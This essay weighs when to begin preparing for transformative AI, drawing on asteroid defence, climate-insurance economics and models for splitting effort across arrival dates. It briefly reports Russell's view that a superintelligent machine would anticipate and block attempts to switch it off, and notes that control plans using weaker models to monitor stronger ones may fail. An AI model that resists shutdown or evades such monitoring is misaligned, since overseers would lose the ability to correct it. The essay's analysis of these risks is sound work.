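Ord gives transformative AI roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, with a median twelve years away. If a preparation takes five years and starts today, it therefore has about a 20% chance of finishing too late. If it starts seven years from now, it finishes in twelve years, and that chance rises to 50%. Ord also gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, so anyone who would accept only a 10% chance of being late should have started two years ago.

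The lead time may be as uncertain as the date. If a preparation is equally likely to take three years or twelve, the chance that starting today is too late is the average of 10% (for three years) and 50% (for twelve), or 30%. All these figures are calculated as if a preparation were worthless until finished, so they understate the value of work that helps at every stage.

### Tegmark's odds and Russell's aliens

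In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) starts from the odds of extinction instead of the date transformative AI will arrive. Half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid the same odds, we might expect the world to rush to deflect it. Tegmark thinks the main responses to AI have instead been denial, mockery and resignation. He supported a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

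Tegmark's figure is near the top of the range that later evidence supports. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites the larger survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome. Tegmark also relies on the comparison more heavily than Russell, who uses it only to show that a distant danger can call for work now. Tegmark's argument requires that a 10% estimate from AI researchers deserve the same response as a 10% estimate from astronomers.

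Henshall's profile of Russell in *TIME* retells another of Russell's comparisons, in which an advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. This resembles AI more closely than an asteroid does. The message gives a range of dates, nobody knows whether the aliens will do harm, and they are clever enough to respond to any defences people prepare. In 2023, after more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for the pause, Russell said that humanity had "returned to the office". But he also thought general-purpose AI had become much more likely to arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

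### How astronomers handle real asteroids

Planetary defence begins with a search for asteroids, before anyone knows of one on a collision course. In 1998 the US Congress set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, which could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have now found nearly 95% of them, according to *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025). In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those wider than 140 metres, which could devastate a region, by 2020. Astronomers have found only about 40% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre wide, and about 10% of those between 45 and 140 metres, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) gives the late 2030s as the expected date for reaching the 140-metre goal.

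A search that Congress expected to take fifteen years will therefore take more than thirty, although astronomers knew how to do it and nobody opposed the aim. The delay is evidence for Russell's argument because it shows that people can badly underestimate how long preparation takes, even when they know the method.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated how often asteroids wider than 140 metres hit Earth. They simulated the paths of five million asteroids over 150 years, and three hit. Roughly 22,800 asteroids of that size exist, so this rate implies about 9 impacts in 100,000 years, or a chance of about 0.9% per century. The estimate is rough, because one more or one fewer simulated hit would have changed it by a third.

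If astronomers find an asteroid wider than about ten metres with more than a 1% chance of impact, the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies the United Nations. Space agencies agreed on this threshold before any asteroid had triggered a warning. Yudkowsky thought AI would never have a shared signal of this kind.

In September 2022, NASA also tested a defence by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. NASA reports that the impact shortened the 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes, and that debris flying off the surface roughly doubled the push. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes the crater that the European spacecraft Hera has since found at the site. Popular Science's *NASA is pumped about its asteroid-smacking accuracy* puts the cost of the test at $325 million and quotes the DART scientist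 Nancy Chabot as saying that a real deflection should happen "years in advance".

Halving the warning time roughly doubles the push a spacecraft must give an asteroid, because the shift in the asteroid's position grows with time. NASA's DART spacecraft changed the speed of the asteroid Dimorphos by 2.6 millimetres a second. A push of that size would shift an asteroid orbiting the Sun by roughly 250 kilometres after one year and 2,500 after ten. Earth, for comparison, is nearly 13,000 kilometres across.

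### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first serious test of this system. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024 and soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause severe local damage. The chance of impact reached 1.2% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the warning network sent its first formal notification, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026).

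The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) records that the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004% five days later. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) calls the asteroid the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. The previous comparable case was Apophis, a much larger asteroid whose chance of impact reached almost 3% in late 2004.

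The chance of impact rose and then suddenly fell because new observations narrowed the range of possible paths, not because the asteroid changed course. Suppose it could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth covers about 1.3% of that line. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. If further observations shorten it again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. An asteroid with a 3% chance of impact will usually show a rise like this before the danger disappears.

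The asteroid was about to become too faint for ground-based telescopes to see until 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in old telescope images, says that 2028 would have been too late to start preparing a mission to deflect it. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found a favourable launch date near the end of 2028, but engineers would have had to start building the spacecraft well before then. If the odds of impact had still been 3% when the asteroid faded, and no better telescope had been available, space agencies would have had to choose between paying for a mission that would probably prove unnecessary and waiting until it was too late.

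Astronomers did face a milder version of this problem, because observations in May 2025 left a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues found it again with the James Webb Space Telescope (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026). They predict that it will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 kilometres and rule out any impact with Earth for the next hundred years. Observers on the ground could not have settled the question until two years later, so better observation can gain as much time as faster engineering.

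### Natural extinction risk

The chance that nature will wipe out humanity is very small. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates its upper limit from how long humans have survived. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests that it is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention the objection that modern civilisation may be more fragile than our ancestors' way of life.

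This limit covers all natural causes together, and asteroids account for only a small part of it. Acemoglu (2021) reports in *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* that Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in a million for asteroids and comets and one in ten for AI. Acemoglu, an economist, thinks the AI risk is far lower and wants public debate to focus on the harm AI is already doing. But even the superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, is about forty times the limit for natural causes over the same period. We can't judge from our long survival whether that estimate is too high, because our ancestors never faced advanced AI.

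Asteroid defence is worth paying for even at such low odds because it is cheap. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $80 billion. DART would justify its cost by removing about 0.4% of that risk, without counting the smaller impacts it might help to prevent.

### Where AI differs from an asteroid

Astronomers can calculate the date and the odds of an impact. De Wit and colleagues predict to within about a minute when 2024 YR4 will pass the Moon in 2032, while forecasts of AGI differ by decades. This difference badly weakens Tegmark's argument. If astronomers announced a 10% chance of impact, others could check the calculation, but the AI researchers' 10% is a personal judgement that about half of their colleagues don't share. It weakens Russell's argument less, because preparation takes time even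 if the date is uncertain. But with an uncertain date, anyone who wants to be ready for early arrival must accept the risk of starting too soon.

New observations usually settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth. When 2024 YR4 had a 3% chance of impact, the sensible response was to keep watching it, and within days new observations had effectively ruled out a collision. No measurement can similarly settle when transformative AI will arrive. Even METR's assessment of Anthropic could not rule out a wait of decades. Waiting for certainty about AI is therefore likely to use up lead time without resolving the question, which strengthens the case for starting early. The same uncertainty makes preparation more expensive, because a programme may have to continue for decades without any confirmation that the danger has passed.

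Nobody loses anything if an asteroid misses, whereas AI could bring large benefits. This weakens the case for any measure that delays AI, since the lost benefits raise the measure's break-even probability. Tegmark answers that superintelligence will be valuable only if its goals match ours. Russell similarly argues that there will be no benefits unless people deal with the risks, citing nuclear power as a warning. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster. But existing plants kept producing electricity, so the example supports only the weaker conclusion that accidents can keep an industry from reaching much of its potential. LEAP's median expert also gives AI a 90% chance of causing no catastrophe on the scale the survey asked about by 2100, even if it advances rapidly.

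People are building AI, so they could also delay its arrival, which they couldn't do with an asteroid. Under Russell's rule, a year's delay helps as much as shortening the preparation by a year. But AI developers compete with one another, and Tegmark accepts that none of them can pause alone. An agreement between rival companies or countries could take years to negotiate, which is a reason to start early, even for those who don't yet want a pause.

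The AI that people are building might also resist their defences, which an asteroid can't do. Russell expects a superintelligent machine to anticipate and prevent any attempt to switch it off, because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. If he is right, people can't count on correcting their mistakes after it arrives, so their preparations have to work beforehand. This difference strengthens the case for urgency for anyone who accepts Russell's account.

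Space agencies have a deflection method that worked once, in NASA's DART mission, while Tegmark admits that AI safety researchers have no trustworthy plan. Russell wrote before DART, and imagined an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, with nobody knowing how long a defence would take. That example now resembles AI more than a real asteroid. When nobody knows the lead time, it makes sense to begin research early, but not to spend heavily on one method before anyone has tested it.

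Researchers who start early may also prepare for the wrong thing. The asteroid that will pass Earth in 2032 is the same one astronomers saw in 2024, but AI can change greatly in eight years. In 2019 Russell wanted to replace what he called the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective people give it. Today's language models, which first learn by predicting text, only partly fit that description. This is probably the best defence of Ng's remark, since some of the work people could have done in 2016 would have been for a different kind of AI. The defence is much less persuasive now that developers can study systems that may closely resemble the first transformative AI.

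### The lead-time argument without the asteroid

Russell's rule applies to any preparation that has to be ready by a certain date, so it doesn't depend on the comparison with an asteroid. The table applies the rule to three possible arrival dates: 2030 (from the updated version of Davidson's model), 2038 (Ord's median) and 2050 (the LEAP experts' median, assuming AGI arrives this century).

| Lead time | Latest start for arrival in 2030 | Latest start for arrival in 2038 | Latest start for arrival in 2050 |
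|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2029 | 2037 | 2049 |
| 5 years | 2025 | 2033 | 2045 |
| 20 years | 2010 | 2018 | 2030 |

Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive in 2050 still has to begin a twenty-year preparation by 2030, but can wait for better evidence before beginning one that takes a year. A distant arrival date is therefore a poor reason to put off slow preparations, though it can be a good reason to put off quick ones.

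The rule can't establish that a danger is serious or that a preparation would work. It also gives only the latest date to begin, and starting earlier may waste effort if the problem later becomes easier to understand. If it is already too late to start a preparation in time for the early dates, the options are to give up on being ready by then, to delay AI, which has its own drawbacks, or to shorten the lead time by doing the slowest parts in advance. For 2024 YR4, engineers could have built a spacecraft before they knew whether they would need to launch it.

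## What does the comparison with climate change support?

Climate change is an obvious precedent for acting early on AI, because governments began to act on it while scientists still disagreed about how bad it would be. In some ways it resembles AI more closely than an asteroid does. People cause the danger, many of them profit from causing it, and nobody can say whether or when the worst would come. Climate economists also developed the best-known argument that uncertainty is a reason to do more, because action is a form of insurance.

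### Climate policy as insurance

The economist Robert Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, thinks the likely effects of warming can't easily justify very deep and immediate cuts in emissions. The case for such cuts rests on a small chance of something much worse. Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compares the decision to buying fire insurance. One adviser tells you not to buy it because houses like yours rarely burn down, and another tells you to buy full cover. Even if they seem equally credible, you shouldn't toss a coin, because losing an uninsured house costs far more than buying insurance you never use.

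Uncertainty strengthens the case for acting when harm grows more than in proportion to its cause. Suppose the damage from warming rises with the square of the temperature change. If warming is certain to be 3 degrees Celsius, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to be 1 degree or 5, the average warming is still 3 degrees, but the average damage is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 units. If every degree did the same damage, the uncertainty would not change the average damage.

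Weitzman argues that the usual economic models barely account for the worst outcomes. In one of the best known, 10 degrees of warming reduces world output by 19%. If the economy grows 2% a year and the warming takes two centuries, that loss is equivalent to growing 1.9% a year instead. But a study he cites found that at 11 or 12 degrees, more than half of today's population would live in places that get so hot at least once a year that about six hours outdoors could kill them.

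### The dismal theorem

The strongest form of the insurance argument is a result that Weitzman called the dismal theorem. It depends on how quickly the chance of an outcome shrinks as the outcome gets more extreme. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, the chance shrinks at least exponentially. With a fat tail, it shrinks much more slowly. Weitzman fitted one curve of each kind to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles:

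| Eventual warming of at least | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 degrees | 15% | 15% |
| 6 degrees | 2% | 6% |
| 10 degrees | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.4% |
| 12 degrees | 1 in 3 billion | 0.8% |

The curves agree except where scientists have little evidence, and there they differ enormously. The figures date from the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, which put the likely range at 2 to 4.5 degrees. The IPCC narrowed that range to 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021, so the tail now looks thinner than Weitzman's.

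The theorem appears in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It starts with a forecaster who knows the centre of a bell curve but not its spread. Suppose the spread is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The chance of a result at least 6 below the centre is one in a billion if the spread is 1 and 2.3% if it is 3. The forecaster has to average the two chances, which gives about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the wider curve.

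In practice the forecaster estimates the spread from past observations. With ten observations and no other information, the forecast follows a fat-tailed curve called the Student-t instead of a bell curve. The chance of a result six estimated spreads below the centre is then about 1 in 15,000. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's. Disasters are also rare, so the data contain few of them.

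The theorem then combines this tail with a standard assumption about risk aversion, which is that the value of an extra unit of consumption is C^(−η). C is consumption as a multiple of today's level, and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, and 100 times as much to one that has lost nine-tenths. If y is the logarithm of C and f(y) is the probability density of each outcome, then:

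expected value of an extra unit = ∫ f(y) × e^(−ηy) dy

As y falls towards ruin, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The total is finite under a bell curve, whose tail shrinks faster than e^(−ηy) grows, but infinite under a Student-t, whose tail shrinks only as a power of y. Taken literally, the infinite total implies that society should give up almost everything it produces to make the future slightly safer.

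Weitzman instead set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people value the survival of civilisation, though nobody knows what figure to use for that value. If people value it at 1,000 times their yearly consumption and face a 0.5% chance of losing it, he calculates that they would pay about 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times their yearly consumption, the same formula gives 33%.

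### Limits on the loss

William Nordhaus, who built the model with the 19% loss, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. He developed the reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). The theorem requires a fat enough tail and a value of consumption that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds the second condition unrealistic because a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion, a large part of world income, to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000.

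To measure the tail, Nordhaus collected output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He concluded that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk. But he found a fatter tail for falls in output of more than 70%. By his formula, an η of about 3.4 would be enough there, which is within the usual range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives. National collapses are also a weak guide to global ones, because a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid.

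For AI, Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. An infinite expected loss is no reason to pay for a measure that can't prevent the worst outcomes.

Pindyck accepts that the tail may be fat and limits the loss instead. He compares two distributions for warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 degrees, and assumes that beyond some temperature things can't get any worse. With η at 2, his formulas give these values for an extra unit of consumption, relative to a world without warming:

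| Temperature beyond which losses stop growing | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 degrees | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 degrees | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30 degrees | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any limit removes the infinity. If the limit is low, the case for action is stronger with the thin-tailed distribution, because it puts more probability on moderately high temperatures. Pindyck concludes that a significant chance of catastrophe is enough to justify insurance, even without a fat tail, if action can greatly reduce that chance.

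Weitzman replies that infinity was always "a side show" and that the main problem is how much the result depends on where the analyst puts the limit. Pindyck's formulas support this. Moving the limit from 10 degrees to 30 more than doubles the fat-tailed figure but hardly changes the thin-tailed one. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), Weitzman adds that Nordhaus uses the same assumption about risk aversion in his own models. If that assumption produces absurd results at the extremes, the conclusions of Nordhaus's models also depend on a doubtful choice.

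Both sides seem partly right. The theorem can't justify unlimited sacrifice, but capping the possible loss still leaves a wide range of defensible answers about how much to sacrifice. Using thin-tailed distributions, *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2012) generally found that people should give up less than 2% of their consumption to limit warming, compared with 83% in Weitzman's example. Weitzman accepted that his argument favours stronger action but doesn't show how much stronger.

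### Several catastrophes, one budget

A government might insure against other dangers besides climate change. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which would be worth 10% of output to prevent if it were the only one. Spending that much on all twelve would take 120% of output, which is more than the economy produces.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers a case in which two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless people prevent them. If only one existed, people would give up 33% of their consumption, both today and at that date, to prevent it. With both threats present, they would give up 40% to prevent one, because people who expect to be poorer put more value on what they have left. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both. If each costs 35% to prevent, the best choice is to prevent one and accept the other, even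 though either would be worth preventing if the other threat remained.

This matters for AI measures that would cost a large share of output, such as a long halt to development. It matters little for a programme that costs 0.01% of output, because Martin and Pindyck find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works when projects are small and few. Spending on climate change is therefore a poor reason to reject an AI programme of that size.

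### What carries over to AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible global catastrophes besides climate change. He examined two of these and found climate change more worrying, because more was known about the limits of those two dangers. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit Earth, and natural selection has already tested countless genes of the kind that might escape from modified crops. He made no similar argument about computers. Advanced AI looks at least as worrying today as climate change did to him in 2009, judging by how little relevant experience and theory there is.

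The theorem adds little, however. Human extinction is a single outcome, and anyone who puts a finite value on preventing it has already capped the loss in the calculation. The decision then depends on the break-even probability, as it does for any other measure. Anyone who refuses to set a cap faces the problem of Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threatened loss can justify giving in to any demand, however improbable the threat.

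The simpler point about uncertainty does apply to transformative AI, with one important difference. Suppose a preparation takes five years. One forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 15 and 25 years from now, and another thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years. Both expect it in 20 years on average, but only the second has a reason to hurry, because that forecast implies a one-in-eight chance that it will arrive before a preparation begun today is ready.

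The long tail of a warming forecast contains the worst damage, but the long tail of an AI timeline contains late arrival dates, which leave more time to prepare. A forecaster who becomes less certain by moving probability from the 2030s to the next century has less reason to hurry. Uncertainty about the date therefore supports early action only if it includes a real chance of early arrival.

Measures meant to insure against a catastrophe can also create dangers. Weitzman wanted analysts to study the worst outcomes of proposed climate solutions, such as the escape of buried carbon dioxide, as carefully as the worst outcomes of warming. An authority powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere would need the same scrutiny.

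### Forecasts without dates

Climate scientists have a physical theory that is older than any clear measurement of the warming. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius used the way carbon dioxide absorbs heat to calculate that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees. His figure was probably too high, but he was right that the Earth would warm.

Later projections have a good record. The climate scientist Henri Drake and his colleagues checked 17 of them, the earliest from 1970, against measured temperatures. All 17 predicted warming, and ten matched the measured rate. After the researchers corrected for wrong guesses about emissions and other outside influences, 14 matched, so the physics in most of the projections was more accurate than the guesses about what people would do.

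AI forecasters can't yet pass a test like that. Cotra also got an input wrong, the pace of algorithmic progress. Correcting it doesn't confirm the rest of her model, because nobody has seen how much computation transformative AI needs. Karnofsky made a similar comparison when he introduced her biological anchors method. Many experts had worked on climate models for decades, while her method had hardly any history.

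Climate policy also shows that a forecast can be useful without a date. In 1990 the IPCC thought that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. Two years later, governments signed the United Nations climate convention despite that threefold range. They could do so because the projections tied the danger to something they could control. On Weitzman's fat-tailed figures, for example, holding greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 700 cuts the chance of at least 5 degrees of eventual warming from 25% to 6.5%. A government can use that comparison without knowing when the warming would arrive.

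The equivalent for AI would be the chance of catastrophe at each level of capability, with and without particular safeguards. LEAP's survey is a start because it covered slow and rapid progress separately, but its figures are judgements not based on a physical theory, and they don't show how much any safeguard would reduce the risk.

### Do climate warnings deserve more belief?

Some critics accept climate warnings but distrust warnings about AI because climate projections have come true, while AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much. Britain's Lighthill report of 1973 found that most researchers were disappointed with the previous 25 years of work, and Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $850 million from 1981 to 1992 without producing the promised thinking machines. Climate scientists also trace the harm through a process that anyone can observe, while many AI warnings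 involve a sudden break with history.

These critics add that the AI story resembles a religious one. The religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, the present order ends and people then live for ever in perfect bodies in a new world.

The resemblance is a reason to check whether people believe the warnings because the story appeals to them, but it can't show that the warnings are false. Environmentalism also has an apocalyptic strand, and that doesn't make the measurements of carbon dioxide wrong. The early failures of AI research are weaker evidence than they once were, because most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. A forecaster who was too optimistic about when AI would arrive may also still have been right about what it could do.

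The critics' comparison is also uneven, because the successful climate projections were of gradual warming and don't confirm predictions that civilisation will collapse. Climate economists rely on judgement for those predictions, much as AI researchers do. Weitzman called his own estimates of extreme warming "unbelievably crude", and he thought nobody knew how much damage 10 degrees of warming would do. A fairer comparison would match measured warming with measured AI progress, and climate catastrophe with AI catastrophe.

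Climate science is still in a better position on both counts, because scientists can at least use physics and the distant past to limit the range of plausible estimates. Nordhaus, for example, used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is almost certainly below about 12 degrees, but AI forecasters have no comparable record.

However, a risk doesn't automatically deserve more money because the warnings about it are more credible. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. Someone who distrusted his AI estimate and divided it by ten would still rank AI higher. They would rank climate change higher if they divided the estimate by more than a hundred, or if they also counted the severe but survivable harm that climate change is much more likely to cause.

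### The politics of the two risks

The IPCC has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. AI now has the yearly *International AI Safety Report* and a United Nations scientific panel, created in 2025, but neither has a comparable body of settled findings to draw on. The IPCC's pace would also be too slow for AI. Each full assessment takes about seven years, and an AI time horizon that doubled every four months would double 21 times in that period.

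Governments can also measure warming every year, and much of the harm grows with it, although ice sheets and forests may collapse past certain thresholds. AI may do enough visible damage as it develops to provoke a response. But if the main danger appears only once a system can resist human control, a record of small, manageable accidents would be little help in judging how close that point is.

In both cases, the people who create the risk benefit now and share the damage with everyone else. A power company earns money from burning coal, while most of the harm falls on other people, many of them not yet born. AI developers have a stronger personal reason to be careful, because a catastrophe could come within their own lifetimes, but competition weakens that reason.

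A country that cuts emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so it is tempted to leave the work to others. AI creates the same temptation, but partial cooperation may achieve less. If countries responsible for nine-tenths of emissions stopped emitting, they would prevent most future warming, whereas if nine of the ten leading AI developers stopped, the tenth might still build a dangerous system, though probably later. However, an agreement on AI would need far fewer participants, because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, while nearly every household and firm causes some emissions.

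Delay weakens climate action because carbon dioxide stays in the air. Weitzman cites estimates that if all emissions stopped, about 70% of the excess over the pre-industrial level would remain after a century and 40% after a thousand years. From a peak of 800 parts per million, the level would fall only to about 650 in the first hundred years. He therefore rejects waiting to see how bad warming gets before correcting course. Pindyck notes that acting early also has an irreversible cost, since nobody can recover money spent on insulation or cleaner cars that prove unnecessary.

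AI is easier to reverse than warming in some ways, because a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. But it can't take back a model that people have already downloaded or a method it has already published. There may also be much less time to notice a mistake. Warming of 10 degrees would probably take centuries, while METR's findings suggest that AI development can double its pace in about a year, which is less time than many governments need to pass a law.

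## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

Because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, people who want to prepare now have to decide which dates to prepare for. A plan for 2028 has to use methods that already exist, while a plan for 2045 can begin by teaching people who are still at school. Money and skilled staff are limited, so preparing for one date usually leaves less for another. The same work may do more good for a less likely date that few people have prepared for, so the most likely date doesn't automatically deserve the most effort.

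### Dividing a budget between dates

A simple model splits the future into periods and asks how much effort, x, to spend on each. The aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

total value = sum over all periods of p × L × f(x)

Here p is the probability that transformative AI arrives in a period, and L is leverage, or how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then. The function f(x) describes how the benefit grows with effort.

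Suppose returns are logarithmic, so f(x) = log(x) and each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. Each small unit of extra effort on a period then adds about p × L / x, which shrinks as x grows. If this amount is larger in one period than in another, moving effort to the period where it is larger raises the total benefit. The best division therefore makes p × L / x equal in every period, so effort should be proportional to p × L.

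In the example below, the probabilities are roughly Ord's and the leverage figures are only illustrative:

| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 1.5 | 0.30 | 31% |
| 5 to 15 years away | 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 41% |
| Later | 40% | 0.7 | 0.28 | 29% |

Early arrival gets almost a third of the effort, although it has only a one-in-five chance. The shares don't need to be exact, since splitting the budget equally would do as much good as 99% of it divided in the best way. But spending 90% on early arrival and 5% on each of the other two periods would do only as much good as 36% of the budget divided in the best way.

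These results depend on how quickly returns diminish. If the benefit grows as x^a, with a below 1, effort should be proportional to (p × L)^(1/(1 − a)), which gives these shares:

| Returns to effort | Within 5 years | 5 to 15 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 31% | 41% | 29% |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 27% | 49% | 24% |
| Nearly constant (a = 0.9) | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| Constant (a = 1) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

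With constant returns, the whole budget goes to the period with the highest p × L. Raising the leverage of early arrival from 1.5 to 2.1 would then move all of it to the next five years, whereas with logarithmic returns the early share would rise only from 31% to 38%. It makes sense to divide the budget when the first efforts on a neglected period do much more good than further efforts on a crowded one, and to put it all into one period only if returns barely diminish or that period is far more important than the others.

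Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that we should expect roughly logarithmic returns because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose making AI safe could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points, and so does going from 100 to 1,000. An extra researcher-year therefore raises the chance ten times as much when 100 have already been done as when 1,000 have. The rule fails for very small efforts, because one researcher-year can't solve a problem that needs at least 10.

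### The case for early dates

Only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives in 2028, while many more will be able to prepare for AI that arrives in 2045. Suppose a charity has one unit of effort to spend now, and other people will later spend another unit on late arrival whatever the charity does. With the probabilities and leverage in the example, that later unit alone would give late arrival more than its share of the combined effort, so the charity should spend nothing on it and divide its own effort 43% to 57% between the two earlier periods. A planner who counts future effort this way shouldn't also give early dates more leverage for being neglected, since that would count the same advantage twice.

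Early arrival may also be more dangerous. Many plans for controlling advanced AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor or train stronger ones, and these plans are less likely to work if capabilities jump quickly. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts faster jumps if AI arrives soon, partly because improvements in software can feed back into AI research more quickly than new chip factories can. It also says early arrival might be safer in one way, because today's models learn from human writing and so absorb a good deal about human values, which a later kind of AI might not do.

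Delaney explains in *What timelines to act on* that the weight this danger gives to early dates depends on a person's view of the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI arrives within five years and 2% otherwise. If there is a 20% chance of early arrival, about 70% of the total risk comes from those five years. But someone who thinks early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster, whatever anyone does, should concentrate on later dates, when their work might change the outcome.

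Delaney also points out that switching from early plans to late ones is easier than switching back. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2031, people who prepared for early arrival can turn to the 2040s with several more years of experience, but people who prepared for the 2040s can't recover the time if it arrives in 2028. A reader commenting on Ord's essay for Forethought similarly argued that work on early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work on late arrival is less useful if AI comes early.

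That is probably true of much technical research, but giving priority to early arrival has drawbacks if AI comes late. Ord worries that people who warn of transformative AI will lose influence if many years pass without it. A charity that spends everything on urgent work may also reach 2035 without the trained staff or political allies it could have gained.

### The case for late dates

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord argued in 2014 for leaving most direct research until later. His main reason, which he called nearsightedness, was that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Early researchers may therefore study the wrong problem, or solve one that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research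 done later.

Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more if done early. A movement gains more from correcting its direction in its first year than in its tenth. Training is also more useful early in a career, when there are more years left to use it. Above all, an hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of work later, because some recruits will recruit others. He therefore recommended more of this groundwork over the following decade and more direct research after that.

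Ord based his original schedule on a survey that gave a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024. Even on that schedule, direct research should now get a larger share of the effort, and his current median for transformative AI is 2038, only twelve years away.

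The main argument for giving late dates some weight remains that the people and money available for this work might grow, by 10% to 25% a year as Forethought suggests. At those rates, they would be 2.4 to 7.5 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2026, and 6 to 69 times as large by the end of 2045. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, another posting of the same note, takes these rates from the recent history of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. That history also shows that such growth can reverse quickly. The movement's committed funds had reached $46 billion by 2021, but $16.5 billion of that came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year.

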